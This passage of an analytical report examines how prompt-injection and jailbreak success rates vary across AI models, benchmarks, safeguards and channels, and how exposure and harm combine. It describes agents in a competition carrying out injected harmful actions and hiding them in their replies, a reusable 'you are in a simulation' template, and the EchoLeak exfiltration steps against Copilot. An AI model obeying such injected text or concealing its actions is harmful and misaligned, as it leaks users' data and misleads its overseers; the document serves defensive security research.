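Howe and colleagues then asked who gains when attacker and defender both get more computing power. For Pythia on the spam task, they compared the compute spent on adversarial training with the compute an attacker then needed for a 2% success rate. On logarithmic scales, the trend for one size of model is a straight line with slope *s*, which corresponds to

Attack compute needed = *k* × (training compute)^*s*

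If the slope is 1, the attacker must double their effort when the defender doubles training, so neither side gains when both increase by the same factor. If the slope is below 1, the attacker needs less than double the effort. Every slope in the comparison was below 1. The next table gives an example with an invented slope of 0.5.

| Training compute | Attack compute needed, slope 1 | Attack compute needed, slope 0.5 |
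|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 64 | 64 | 8 |

In the last column, more training still increases the compute an attacker needs, but by a smaller factor than it increases the defender's compute. If both sides use 16 times as much compute, the attacker has four times what it needs for a 2% success rate and will succeed more than 2% of the time. The slopes were even lower when the attacker used a method or position that the training had not covered.

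With the same amount of adversarial training, larger models took more compute to attack, so they have a higher *k* in the formula. With a slope of 0.5, a tenfold rise in *k* helps the defender as much as 100 times more adversarial training on the smaller model. If the trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more compute than defending it. But this comparison counts only the compute for adversarial training and leaves out the much larger amount needed to build the larger model.

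The test also compares how fast each side's compute grows, not how much each side uses in total. A developer trains a model once, while the attacker in these experiments had to search for a new attack on every text. A defender who does badly on this test could still be far ahead in practice, unless attackers can reuse the attacks they find.

A better defence might change the slopes. The researchers point out that GCG is a slow way to produce training examples, and that methods such as latent adversarial training might be more efficient. They also measured classifiers, so we cannot apply the exact slopes to an assistant that writes and acts.

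### Attackers who also improve

GCG works the same way whatever the target, but an attacker who uses a language model to write prompts can switch to a more capable model. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models. More capable attacking models succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacking model.

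On this evidence, the gap between the attacker's and the target's capabilities matters more than the target's capability alone. If the email assistant gets a better model, a stranger who keeps using last year's attacking model should succeed less often, but one who downloads a newer open model may succeed as often as before. People who write attacks by hand cannot upgrade themselves, so they may become less effective over time, and a test that relies on them may make new models look safer than they are.

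### Thirteen models in one competition

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition that allows a comparison between companies. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts at prompt injection in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 of those attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate was 4.82% for agents that used tools, 3.13% for agents that operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks, and 2.51% for coding agents.

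In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it in its final reply. The attack success rates therefore understate how often agents carried out the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate, at 8.5%, but it carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those.

The researchers measured capability with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores were slightly harder to attack (correlation −0.31), but this could easily be chance (p = 0.3). With only 13 models, the correlation would have needed to reach about 0.55 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so the competition cannot rule out a moderate link.

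The results show that capability leaves most of the difference in attack success rates unexplained. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored about 85% on the science questions, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. The researchers concluded that a model's family and how its developer trained it mattered more than its capability.

The pattern was clearer within the Claude 4.5 family, where attacks succeeded on 1.3% of attempts against Haiku, 1.0% against the more capable Sonnet and 0.5% against Opus, the most capable. Among Qwen2.5 chat models, larger ones also resisted attacks better once every model had been through safety training. But a developer may put more safety work into its best model, so the order within a family does not prove that greater capability made the models more resistant.

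Attacks that broke robust models were also unusually likely to work on other models. The researchers tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, while none of those that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, succeeded with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can reuse such a template with almost no effort, which removes some of the protection that comes from having to search for each attack separately.

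The competition made attacks easier in one way, because participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A stranger writing to the email assistant would have to guess both. However, participants had only one message in which to succeed.

### One model, eight rates

Claude Opus 4.5 appears in several tests, so its results can show how much a single model's rate depends on the test. This is useful to know before comparing releases.

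The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers an earlier benchmark from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition. The benchmark used attacks that Gray Swan considered very strong. Anthropic measured browser attacks, allowing the attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Cisco tested jailbreaks, first in single messages and then in conversations.

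| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Competition, all attempts | 0.5% |
| Successful competition attacks, tried again | 2.5% |
| Earlier Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 4.7% |
| Earlier Gray Swan benchmark, within 100 attempts | 63% |
| Browser attacks, model alone | 8.0% |
| Browser attacks, with improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| Jailbreaks in a single message | 2.19% |
| Jailbreaks over a conversation | 11.16% |

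The highest rate is 126 times the lowest for the same model, so a lower rate in a newer release means little unless the developer gave both models the same test.

Anthropic compared four models in the browser test. Attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against both Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, so that upgrade did not improve robustness. Improved safeguards around the models cut the rates to 2.0% and 1.9%. Without these safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time, which was better than either Sonnet model, but switching from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 helped much less than adding the safeguards did.

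Rankings can also change with the kind of attack. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports Cisco's tests of 15 closed models. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro about 18% of the time with single messages and about 73% of the time in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high attack success rate with single messages but the lowest of all in conversations, at about 8%. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 2.74% with single messages, far below Nova 2 Lite's, to 24.68% in conversations.

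### From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8 and describes it as substantially more capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares the two models on several prompt injection tests.

One benchmark uses 1,130 stored attacks from a later Gray Swan competition with 28 scenarios. Gray Swan built the benchmark with Anthropic, other developers and two government institutes. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts.

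| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Attack success fell by almost two-thirds between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but hardly changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Within the GPT-5.6 generation, Sol was both the most capable version and the hardest to attack. These results again suggest that more capable models resist attacks better when their training is similar, but that a new release does not guarantee an improvement.

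Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards, but it tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. This could make the other companies' models look more resistant to attack than they are. But Anthropic also helped build the benchmark and had long worked on this kind of attack, so its models may have had more relevant training.

The other tests used attack methods refined on earlier models or on the test cases. For coding and computer use, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, with 200 attempts per scenario. For browsers, it used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario. The next table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting. "Protected" means with probes in the coding and computer-use tests, and with auto mode in the browser test. Auto mode combines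 probes on incoming text with a classifier that can block the agent's actions.

| Model | Coding | Coding, protected | Computer use | Computer use, protected | Browser | Browser, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 7.14% | 5.11% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 0.54% | 0.25% | 3.70% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 2.25% | 1.46% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.82% | 0.46% | 29.7% | 0% |

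Without protection, Opus 5 cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded by a factor of about 13 in coding and computer use and by a factor of more than eight in the browser. The improvement looks smaller when measured by scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, which in coding fell from 23 of 40 to 13 of 40. An attacker who kept trying would therefore have noticed less of a change than the drop in the per-attempt success rate suggests.

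Robustness in the table does not closely follow capability. Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's mid-range line, resisted coding and browser attacks better than Opus 5. Mythos 5 was among the most robust models against coding attacks, yet browser attacks worked on it almost as often as on Opus 4.8.

In the browser, safeguards mattered more than the choice of model. Auto mode reduced successful attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% of attempts to one success in 1,290 attempts. Opus 4.8 with auto mode was therefore safer than Sonnet 5 without it, although Sonnet 5 was the most robust model in that test. In computer use, probes alone protected Opus 4.8 much less, and at least one attack still worked in eight of its 14 scenarios.

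The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted the browser result with OpenAI's admission the previous December that nobody may ever fully solve the problem. The headline goes further than the evidence, because Anthropic recorded no failures only for its own product with auto mode on. Even in that setup, no failures in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. Anthropic also does not say whether the testers developed their attacks with auto mode on. This matters because Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defences they tested only after adapting the attacks to each one.

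### Why Opus 4.8 looked worse than earlier models

Opus 4.8 is a poor starting point for a trend because it appears to have been unusually weak. According to VentureBeat, attacks on the older Opus 4.6 succeeded in 0% of coding attempts in Anthropic's earlier tests. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of coding attempts with reasoning and 17.44% without. Compared with Opus 4.6, Opus 5 would seem slightly less robust in coding.

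In computer use, Opus 4.8 resisted attacks better than Opus 4.6, so the apparent decline in robustness was not general. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against Opus 4.6, and 200 attempts broke 78.6% of scenarios, or 57.1% with safeguards. Against Opus 4.8, 7.14% of attempts succeeded, and attacks broke half the scenarios.

Anthropic gives no reason in the Opus 5 card for the jump from zero in coding, but a change in the test could explain part of it. The company keeps improving its attackers, and according to the card, Shade had practised on "a previous set of models" before it attacked the latest ones. An older version of Shade might have done worse against Opus 4.8 too. But a harder test would affect every model, and in the same test Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 had rates below 0.5%.

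Shade's practice may also have put Opus 4.8 at a particular disadvantage. Opus 4.8 was older than the other three models in the table, so Shade was more likely to have learned to attack it or a close relative. The results on stored attacks are consistent with this. Opus 4.8 did slightly better than Sonnet 5 on those attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on many different models, but more than 20 times worse against Shade's coding attacks.

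This cannot be the whole explanation if Mythos 5 was also new to the browser attackers, since they succeeded against it 29.7% of the time. Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 may share a real weakness in reading web pages. Reasoning more than halved the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. Reasoning mostly helped other models. Cisco found, for example, that it roughly halved successful multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast.

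Most likely, the model had a real weakness and the attacks also happened to suit it. If so, Opus 5's improvement comes partly from better training and partly from facing an attacker that had practised on something else. Testing each model against a new attacker that works on it directly would separate the two effects. Anthropic used to report such a test, a contest that rewarded participants for attacking its latest model, but it had not yet set one up for Opus 5 when it published the card.

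### What other developers publish

Other companies publish less about individual channels. VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents from spring 2026 lists four kinds of injection test for Opus 4.8 and one for GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 test used known attacks on connectors to outside services. Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models, and Meta relied on AgentDojo. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether GPT-5.5 or Gemini had become more robust in coding, for example.

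OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct attacks on the rule that higher-ranking instructions override lower ones, and 97.13% robust to indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If both scores are shares of attacks resisted, about 1 direct attack in 10,000 succeeded, compared with 1 indirect attack in 35. The two tests may differ in difficulty, but the gap suggests that the channels an agent adds can remain much weaker than the direct channel, which OpenAI has defended longest.

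### Independent tests

Tests by outsiders avoid some of these problems, since the developer does not choose the attacks or decide what to publish. In July 2026 FAR.AI, the research organisation where Howe and several of his colleagues worked, released a ranking of jailbreak resistance. FAR.AI combined more than 60 published techniques into 1,000 random attacks and 500 guided by experts (FAR.AI, 2026, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*). It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons.

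| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 |

All four were leading models of their time, so differences in capability probably don't explain a gap this large. The result supports the weak version of the argument, because it shows that compensating work can stop attacks that are already public. It is less informative about new attacks, and FAR.AI itself calls the test a minimum that a secure model should pass.

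GPT-5.6 Sol's results also show why jailbreaks and injections need separate tests. The model withstood every universal jailbreak in this search, but in Anthropic's comparison, stored injections succeeded against it 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

By December 2026, Gray Swan had opened a public tracker of its own results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, resisted injection best, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attempts. Anthropic's models were close behind. Two open models were among the least resistant. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had a rate of 94.3%, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

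Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. When they tried the stored attacks on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 16% succeeded, down from 45%. Those attacks weren't written for Gemini 3 Pro, which probably helped it, but the later results suggest that much of the gain was real. A developer can evidently go from last place to first within a few releases.

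Argon's 2.3% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, however. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* refers to version 2.0 of the injection benchmark, while Anthropic's card used attacks from early 2026. Anthropic had also dropped an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models were scoring close to the maximum. Replacing a test that has become too easy is sensible, but it interrupts the series of scores needed to measure progress.

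The open models' results do not contradict the benefit of capability, since nobody has published a comparison that holds training constant. They still matter for how people use these models because, as Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter pointed out, a company running an open model on its own servers depends on whatever resistance the model has by default. He also warned that attackers had begun to use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions.

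### Rates over time and the quality of training

Three large contests give a rough idea of whether attackers or defenders have gained:

| Contest | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 1.8 million | 3.4% |
| The competition with 13 models | 272,000 | 3.2% |
| November 2026 | 5.7 million | 2.8% |

The first row comes from The Decoder, which reported more than 62,000 successes, and the last comes from Gray Swan. Models improved greatly over this period, but the average success rate barely fell. Attackers may have improved almost as fast as the models. The organisers may also have chosen tasks that were difficult but possible, which would keep the rate steady however the models changed. The contests used different scenarios and counted attempts differently, so the small decline doesn't measure progress.

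Individual models also differ widely from the averages. In November 2026, the rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Terra had been easier to hijack than Sol in the GPT-5.6 generation, so a developer's most capable model is not always the hardest to hijack.

If training explains much of the difference, more of it should help, but the examples have to vary. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A larger collection may repeat the same attack many times. This fits the position test by Howe and colleagues, in which models learned to resist hostile tokens at the end of a text but not at the start.

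Schneier (2026), whose older essays supplied the general argument, welcomed the gains in the Opus 5 figures in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. He wrote that preventing the attack is "impossible in the general case" but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The January essay on his site had expressed less certainty that prevention is impossible and less hope about progress in specific cases. One reader objected that the research behind the impossibility claim concerned jailbreaks, and that the claim might not apply to a model that did not read everything as a single stream of tokens. Premise 3 does not depend on who is right, because it concerns how often attacks succeed, not whether some attack always exists.

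## Weighing more inputs against lower failure rates

In the figures Schneier quotes, stored injections succeeded on the first attempt 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8. An assistant that switched from the older model to the newer one would suffer fewer successful attacks only if it received less than 2.5 times as many hostile inputs as before. Premise 3 is about this comparison, so testing it requires a count of hostile inputs as well as a success rate.

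### The break-even condition

Suppose *N* hostile inputs reach the email assistant in a month and each succeeds with probability *p*. The expected number of successful attacks is *N* × *p*. If a new capability multiplies *N* by *g*, *p* must fall to *p*/*g* to keep that number the same.

This rule holds even if the attempts influence one another, because expected numbers add. The chance that at least one attack succeeds equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ only if the attempts are independent.

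In an invented example, a company's assistant receives 10 hostile inputs a month and obeys 5% of them, which gives 0.5 expected successes a month. The company then adds a browser and a better model. The assistant receives 1,000 hostile inputs a month and obeys 0.2% of them, which gives 2 expected successes. Each input is 25 times less likely to work, but there are 100 times as many. To keep expected successes at 0.5, the company would need a model that obeyed only 0.05% of hostile inputs.

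The number of hostile inputs itself depends on how much the assistant reads and how much of that is hostile:

Expected successes = items read × hostile share × *p*

The next table extends the example. The last column assumes independent attempts.

| Situation | Items read | Hostile share | Hostile inputs | *p* | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 40% |
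| After, same hostile share | 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 | 86% |
| After, a quarter of the share | 100,000 | 0.25% | 250 | 0.2% | 0.5 | 39% |
| After, a tenth of the share | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 0.2% | 0.2 | 18% |

The same upgrade can therefore make the assistant safer or less safe, depending on which pages the browser opens. If the browser mostly visits well-run sites, the extra reading exposes the assistant to few additional attacks.

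Attackers can also raise *N* when *p* falls. If a stranger's emails used to work once in 20 tries and now work once in 500, the stranger can send 25 times as many to succeed as often, with almost no extra money or effort. A lower *p* protects the user better if each attempt takes the attacker some money or effort, or if a mail filter blocks the sender after a few tries.

### Whether repeated attempts are independent

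Results for Claude Opus 4.5 provide a test of the independence formula. Gray Swan measured how often stored attacks broke the model within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, using a benchmark described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). The attacks came from the spring 2025 contest, in which people attacked agents in 44 scenarios.

Anthropic explains the method in the Opus 4.5 system card and presents the results as charts. Willison (2025) wrote out the numbers from the launch announcement's chart in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, and The Decoder reports the same figures for Opus 4.5. The table also shows what the formula predicts from each model's single-attempt rate.

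| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | Predicted | 100 attempts | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 53% | 72.4% | over 99% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 58% | 85.6% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 74% | 87.8% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 74% | 92.0% | over 99% |

Every model resisted attacks better than the formula predicts, and for Opus 4.5 the gap at 100 attempts is 36 percentage points. Differences between scenarios can explain this. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios and no chance in the other 37%, the success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, which almost exactly match the reported figures.

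Data on jailbreaks support this explanation. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* found that the formula worked for each of Hughes and colleagues' harmful requests individually, but not for the average across them.

But the 37% may not be safe. The published benchmark has 4,700 attacks for 44 scenarios, or about 107 each. If Anthropic's version was similar, 100 attempts would have used nearly all the stored attacks for a scenario, and a new attack might still have worked. In the original contest, participants who could write new attacks broke every model in every type of behaviour tested.

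Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derive a formula for unequal success rates. They assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large *N*,

Success within *N* attempts ≈ 1 − *C* × *N*^(−α)

Here *C* is a constant, and α is small when many requests have success rates close to zero. Tests on jailbreaks used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of less than two percentage points.

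For Opus 4.5, the share of unbroken scenarios fell from 66.4% at 10 attempts to 37.0% at 100, an α of about 0.25. If that trend continued, 1,000 attempts would break 79% of scenarios, but if the remaining scenarios were unbreakable, the figure would stay at 63%. Measurements up to 100 attempts cannot distinguish these two cases, and a small test set provides little information about the rarest successes. *Escaping Alignment* argues that the test sets' limited size can explain an apparent change in the growth of success rates at very large *N*.

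The formula also fails when attackers learn from their failures. In Anthropic's coding test, Shade succeeded against Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning in 0.7% of single attempts. If the attempts were independent, that rate would break 75% of scenarios within 200 attempts, but Shade broke 17.5%.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in jailbreaks by TAP, a method that refines its prompts over several steps. Of its 477 successes against Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, and few came after the second. Refinement evidently helped less than starting with a request the model was already likely to answer.

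Repeated attempts at one task are therefore less dangerous than the independence formula implies. But a new capability also gives the attacker new tasks to attack. Based on the Opus 4.5 figures, an attacker who made 100 attempts in each of three randomly chosen scenarios would succeed in at least one about 95% of the time, because the chance of failing in all three is 0.37³, or about 5%.

### Who gains from a new channel

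As with image input, a new channel helps an attacker who can already reach the assistant only if it is weaker than the existing channels. But someone who previously had no way to reach the assistant gains from the new channel however well the company defends it.

Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time through the chat window and 1% through the inbox. The company adds a browser, and anyone can publish a page for it to read. The next table shows each person's best chance of success with a single attempt.

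| Attacker | Before | Browser attacks succeed 0.5% of the time | Browser attacks succeed 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, attempting a jailbreak | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| A stranger who knows the user's address | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| A stranger who can only publish a page | 0% | 0.5% | 3% |

Even the better-defended browser adds risk, because it lets in the third group, which may be much larger than the other two. A company that compared only its channels' success rates would miss this.

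In the spring 2025 contest, agents were more vulnerable to attacks through the new channel, outside data, than to direct attacks made in conversation. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an average success rate of 27.1% for instructions hidden in outside data and 5.7% for direct attacks. The difference was largest for prohibited actions, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The two kinds of attack did not cover exactly the same goals, so the channel may not account for the whole difference.

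By November 2025, direct attacks had apparently become more successful than indirect ones against some models. According to the Opus 4.5 system card, attack success rates rose for every model when Gray Swan added direct attacks to a test of hidden instructions, so the direct attacks must have worked more often on average. In OpenAI's later results for GPT-6 Sol, direct attacks were far less successful than indirect ones. Developers therefore cannot assume that the newest channel is always the weakest.

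Which channel is weakest can also depend on how many attempts the attacker has. The following rates come from Anthropic's tests with Shade, without added safeguards.

| Model | Coding, 1 attempt | Computer use, 1 attempt | Coding, 200 attempts | Computer use, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, extended reasoning | 0.3% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5, standard | 0.7% | 0.71% | 17.5% | 28.6% |
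| Sonnet 4.5, extended reasoning | 17.7% | 14.2% | 70.0% | 85.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5, standard | 29.9% | 28.4% | 87.5% | 85.7% |

With extended reasoning, Sonnet 4.5 was easier to attack through coding tasks on the first attempt, but easier to attack through computer use when attackers had 200 attempts. For standard Opus 4.5, the attack success rates in the two settings were almost equal on the first attempt and clearly different after more attempts. The computer-use rates within 200 attempts are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that the test had only 14 scenarios. If so, one or two scenarios could account for most of these differences.

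Feng and colleagues found a clearer reversal between two jailbreak methods used on GPT-4.1-mini. The random changes introduced by Hughes and colleagues worked less often than a rival method on the first attempt, but more often within 15 attempts. A company that ranks channels by their single-attempt rates could therefore protect the wrong one against a persistent attacker.

A channel that resists attacks better on average can still help an attacker if it is weaker on a particular task, as tool descriptions may have been for GPT-4o on travel tasks.

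### How much hostile content agents read

Researchers have measured success rates far more often than exposure. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* has the largest published count for the web. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches. They confirmed injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000.

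Site operators had written about 80% of the injections in the crawl, often to interfere with programs that collect their content rather than to harm an agent's user. With two additional sources, the researchers confirmed 15,387 injections. Of these, 8,469 were meant to make a model produce garbage, 4,093 to restrict the use of data and 3,096 to expose automated visitors (some had more than one purpose). Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or hidden instructions, and 157 to run destructive commands.

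The researchers also asked 13 models to summarize a sample of the pages. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Multiplying this rate by the share of pages that contain injections gives roughly one successful injection for every 8 million pages read. This estimate is rough because the researchers sampled distinct prompts rather than weighting them by how often they appear, and the models had no tools.

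The number of injections is a lower bound because a search for known English phrases misses disguised instructions and most other languages. The crawl also leaves out many pages behind logins and can miss injections that a site shows only to AI agents. Agents also don't read the web at random. Injections were rarer on the most popular sites overall, but relatively common on some job and shopping sites, where an agent might do much of its work.

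Google searched the same public archive and found mostly pranks, attempts to promote businesses and simple experiments. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If they grew at that rate for a year, there would be about three times as many, so *p* would have to fall by two-thirds to keep expected successes level for an agent that read the same amount. One three-month change is weak evidence for such a trend, and Google did not publish the underlying numbers.

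Google expects attacks to become more common because more capable assistants are more valuable targets and AI helps attackers automate their work. If so, a more capable model could attract more hostile inputs even if its developer gave it no new input channels.

The share of hostile content also differs between channels. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 files that websites provide specifically for AI systems and found injections in only a few. The share of malicious skills in the marketplace audit that Wu, Shi and colleagues cite is about 200 times the share of crawled pages with injections, although the two studies defined and searched for hostile content differently.

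None of these counts covers private email, shared documents or attacks on a particular person. Suppose an assistant reads 1,000 random web pages a day and obeys 1% of the injections it encounters. At the rate of injections found in the crawl, it would obey one about every 34 years. If a stranger sent the same assistant 100 emails containing injections, it would obey one on average. Anthropic called a 1% attack success rate a "meaningful risk", which is easier to understand for the targeted emails than for the random web pages.

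Anthropic's browser test measures how often attacks succeed once a model encounters them, so it leaves out how often an ordinary user's agent would encounter one. A study of exposure would record how many emails, pages and tool outputs deployed agents read, and what share of each was hostile. Anthropic says it already scans all untrusted content that enters its browser agent's context. A count of the attacks those scans flag, with a manual check for false alarms and missed attacks, could partly measure exposure, but Anthropic's account of its browser defences does not include one.

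## How likely an attack is to succeed and how much harm it does

The break-even rule gives every successful attack the same weight, so a leaked lunch menu counts as much as a leaked payroll. Adding severity to the calculation gives

Expected harm = hostile inputs × chance that each succeeds × average harm per success

The next table applies this to the email assistant, using invented figures.

| What the assistant can do | Hostile inputs a month | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm a month |
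|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise mail | 100 | 1% | $50 | $50 |
| Summarise and send mail | 100 | 1% | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| The same, with a better model | 100 | 0.1% | $5,000 | $500 |
| Also pay bills, with the better model | 100 | 0.1% | $50,000 | $5,000 |

The better model cuts successful attacks to a tenth, but giving it access to the bank account cancels that gain. Anthropic's improvement in coding from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, which cut the success rate per attempt by a factor of about 13, would likewise offset at most a 13-fold rise in harm per successful attack. The average loss also doesn't show how large the worst loss could be, which matters because a company might survive a hundred losses of $500 but not a single loss of $50,000.

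In this calculation, an attack succeeds when the model follows the hostile instruction. If an attack succeeded only when invoices left the company, giving the model permission to send mail would raise the success rate from zero, and likelihood and severity would no longer be separate. Agent benchmarks often define success by the outcome in this way, so their success rates can rise when an agent gains a tool, even if the model follows hostile instructions no more often.

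A capability can affect likelihood, severity, both or neither:

| | Successful attacks about as likely | Successful attacks more likely |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per success about the same** | A faster model | A longer context in a chatbot that only prints answers |
| **Harm per success higher** | Permission to send mail, for an agent that reads the same text as before | A web browser |

These are typical effects. A longer context leaves room for many-shot jailbreaking but does not weaken every model. A faster model could let an attacker make more attempts in an hour. The browser belongs in the last cell because it brings in text written by strangers and can also send data out.

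### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Some capabilities are harmless until a developer combines them. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker may have written, and a way to communicate externally. The attack requires all three because the attacker needs private data to steal, untrusted content to give the model instructions, and an external channel to get the data out.

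Suppose a developer adds a way out to four different assistants:

| What the assistant already has | Data theft possible before | Data theft possible after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither of the other two | No | No |
| Private data only | No | No |
| Untrusted content only | No | No |
| Private data and untrusted content | No | Yes |

The new tool raises the risk only in the last row, whereas it would raise it by the same amount in every row if the risks added up. An assistant that reads strangers' mail and confidential files may obey hostile instructions for months and produce nothing worse than an odd summary, but the same weakness becomes serious once the assistant gains permission to send mail. A developer who reviewed only the mail tool would find nothing wrong with it.

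One tool can also supply all three. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. The connector could read public comments, access private projects and publish changes.

Willison wrote in June 2025 that if an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can send information out, an attacker can "easily" trick it into leaking the data. How easily now depends heavily on the model, because the theft works only if the model follows the attacker's instructions. This combination covers only data theft. An attacker could also get an agent to delete files or spend money if it reads untrusted content and is able to take those actions, even if it has no access to private data.

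### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an employee's mail and files, had a way out that was hard to notice. It could not send mail. In January 2025 researchers at the company Aim Security nevertheless found a method of getting data out, which they called EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how it worked:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like a business request to a person, which gets it past Microsoft's filter for prompt injections.
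2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files.
3. Copilot follows the email's instructions and puts an image in its answer, with confidential data in the image's web address. It writes the address in a format that Microsoft's link filter does not catch.
4. The chat window loads the image automatically. It accepts images only from approved sites, so the address leads to a Microsoft Teams service, which passes the request on to the attacker's server.

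EchoLeak works without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to take data from an AI product in real use, but the data went to researchers who were testing it. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025) treats it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

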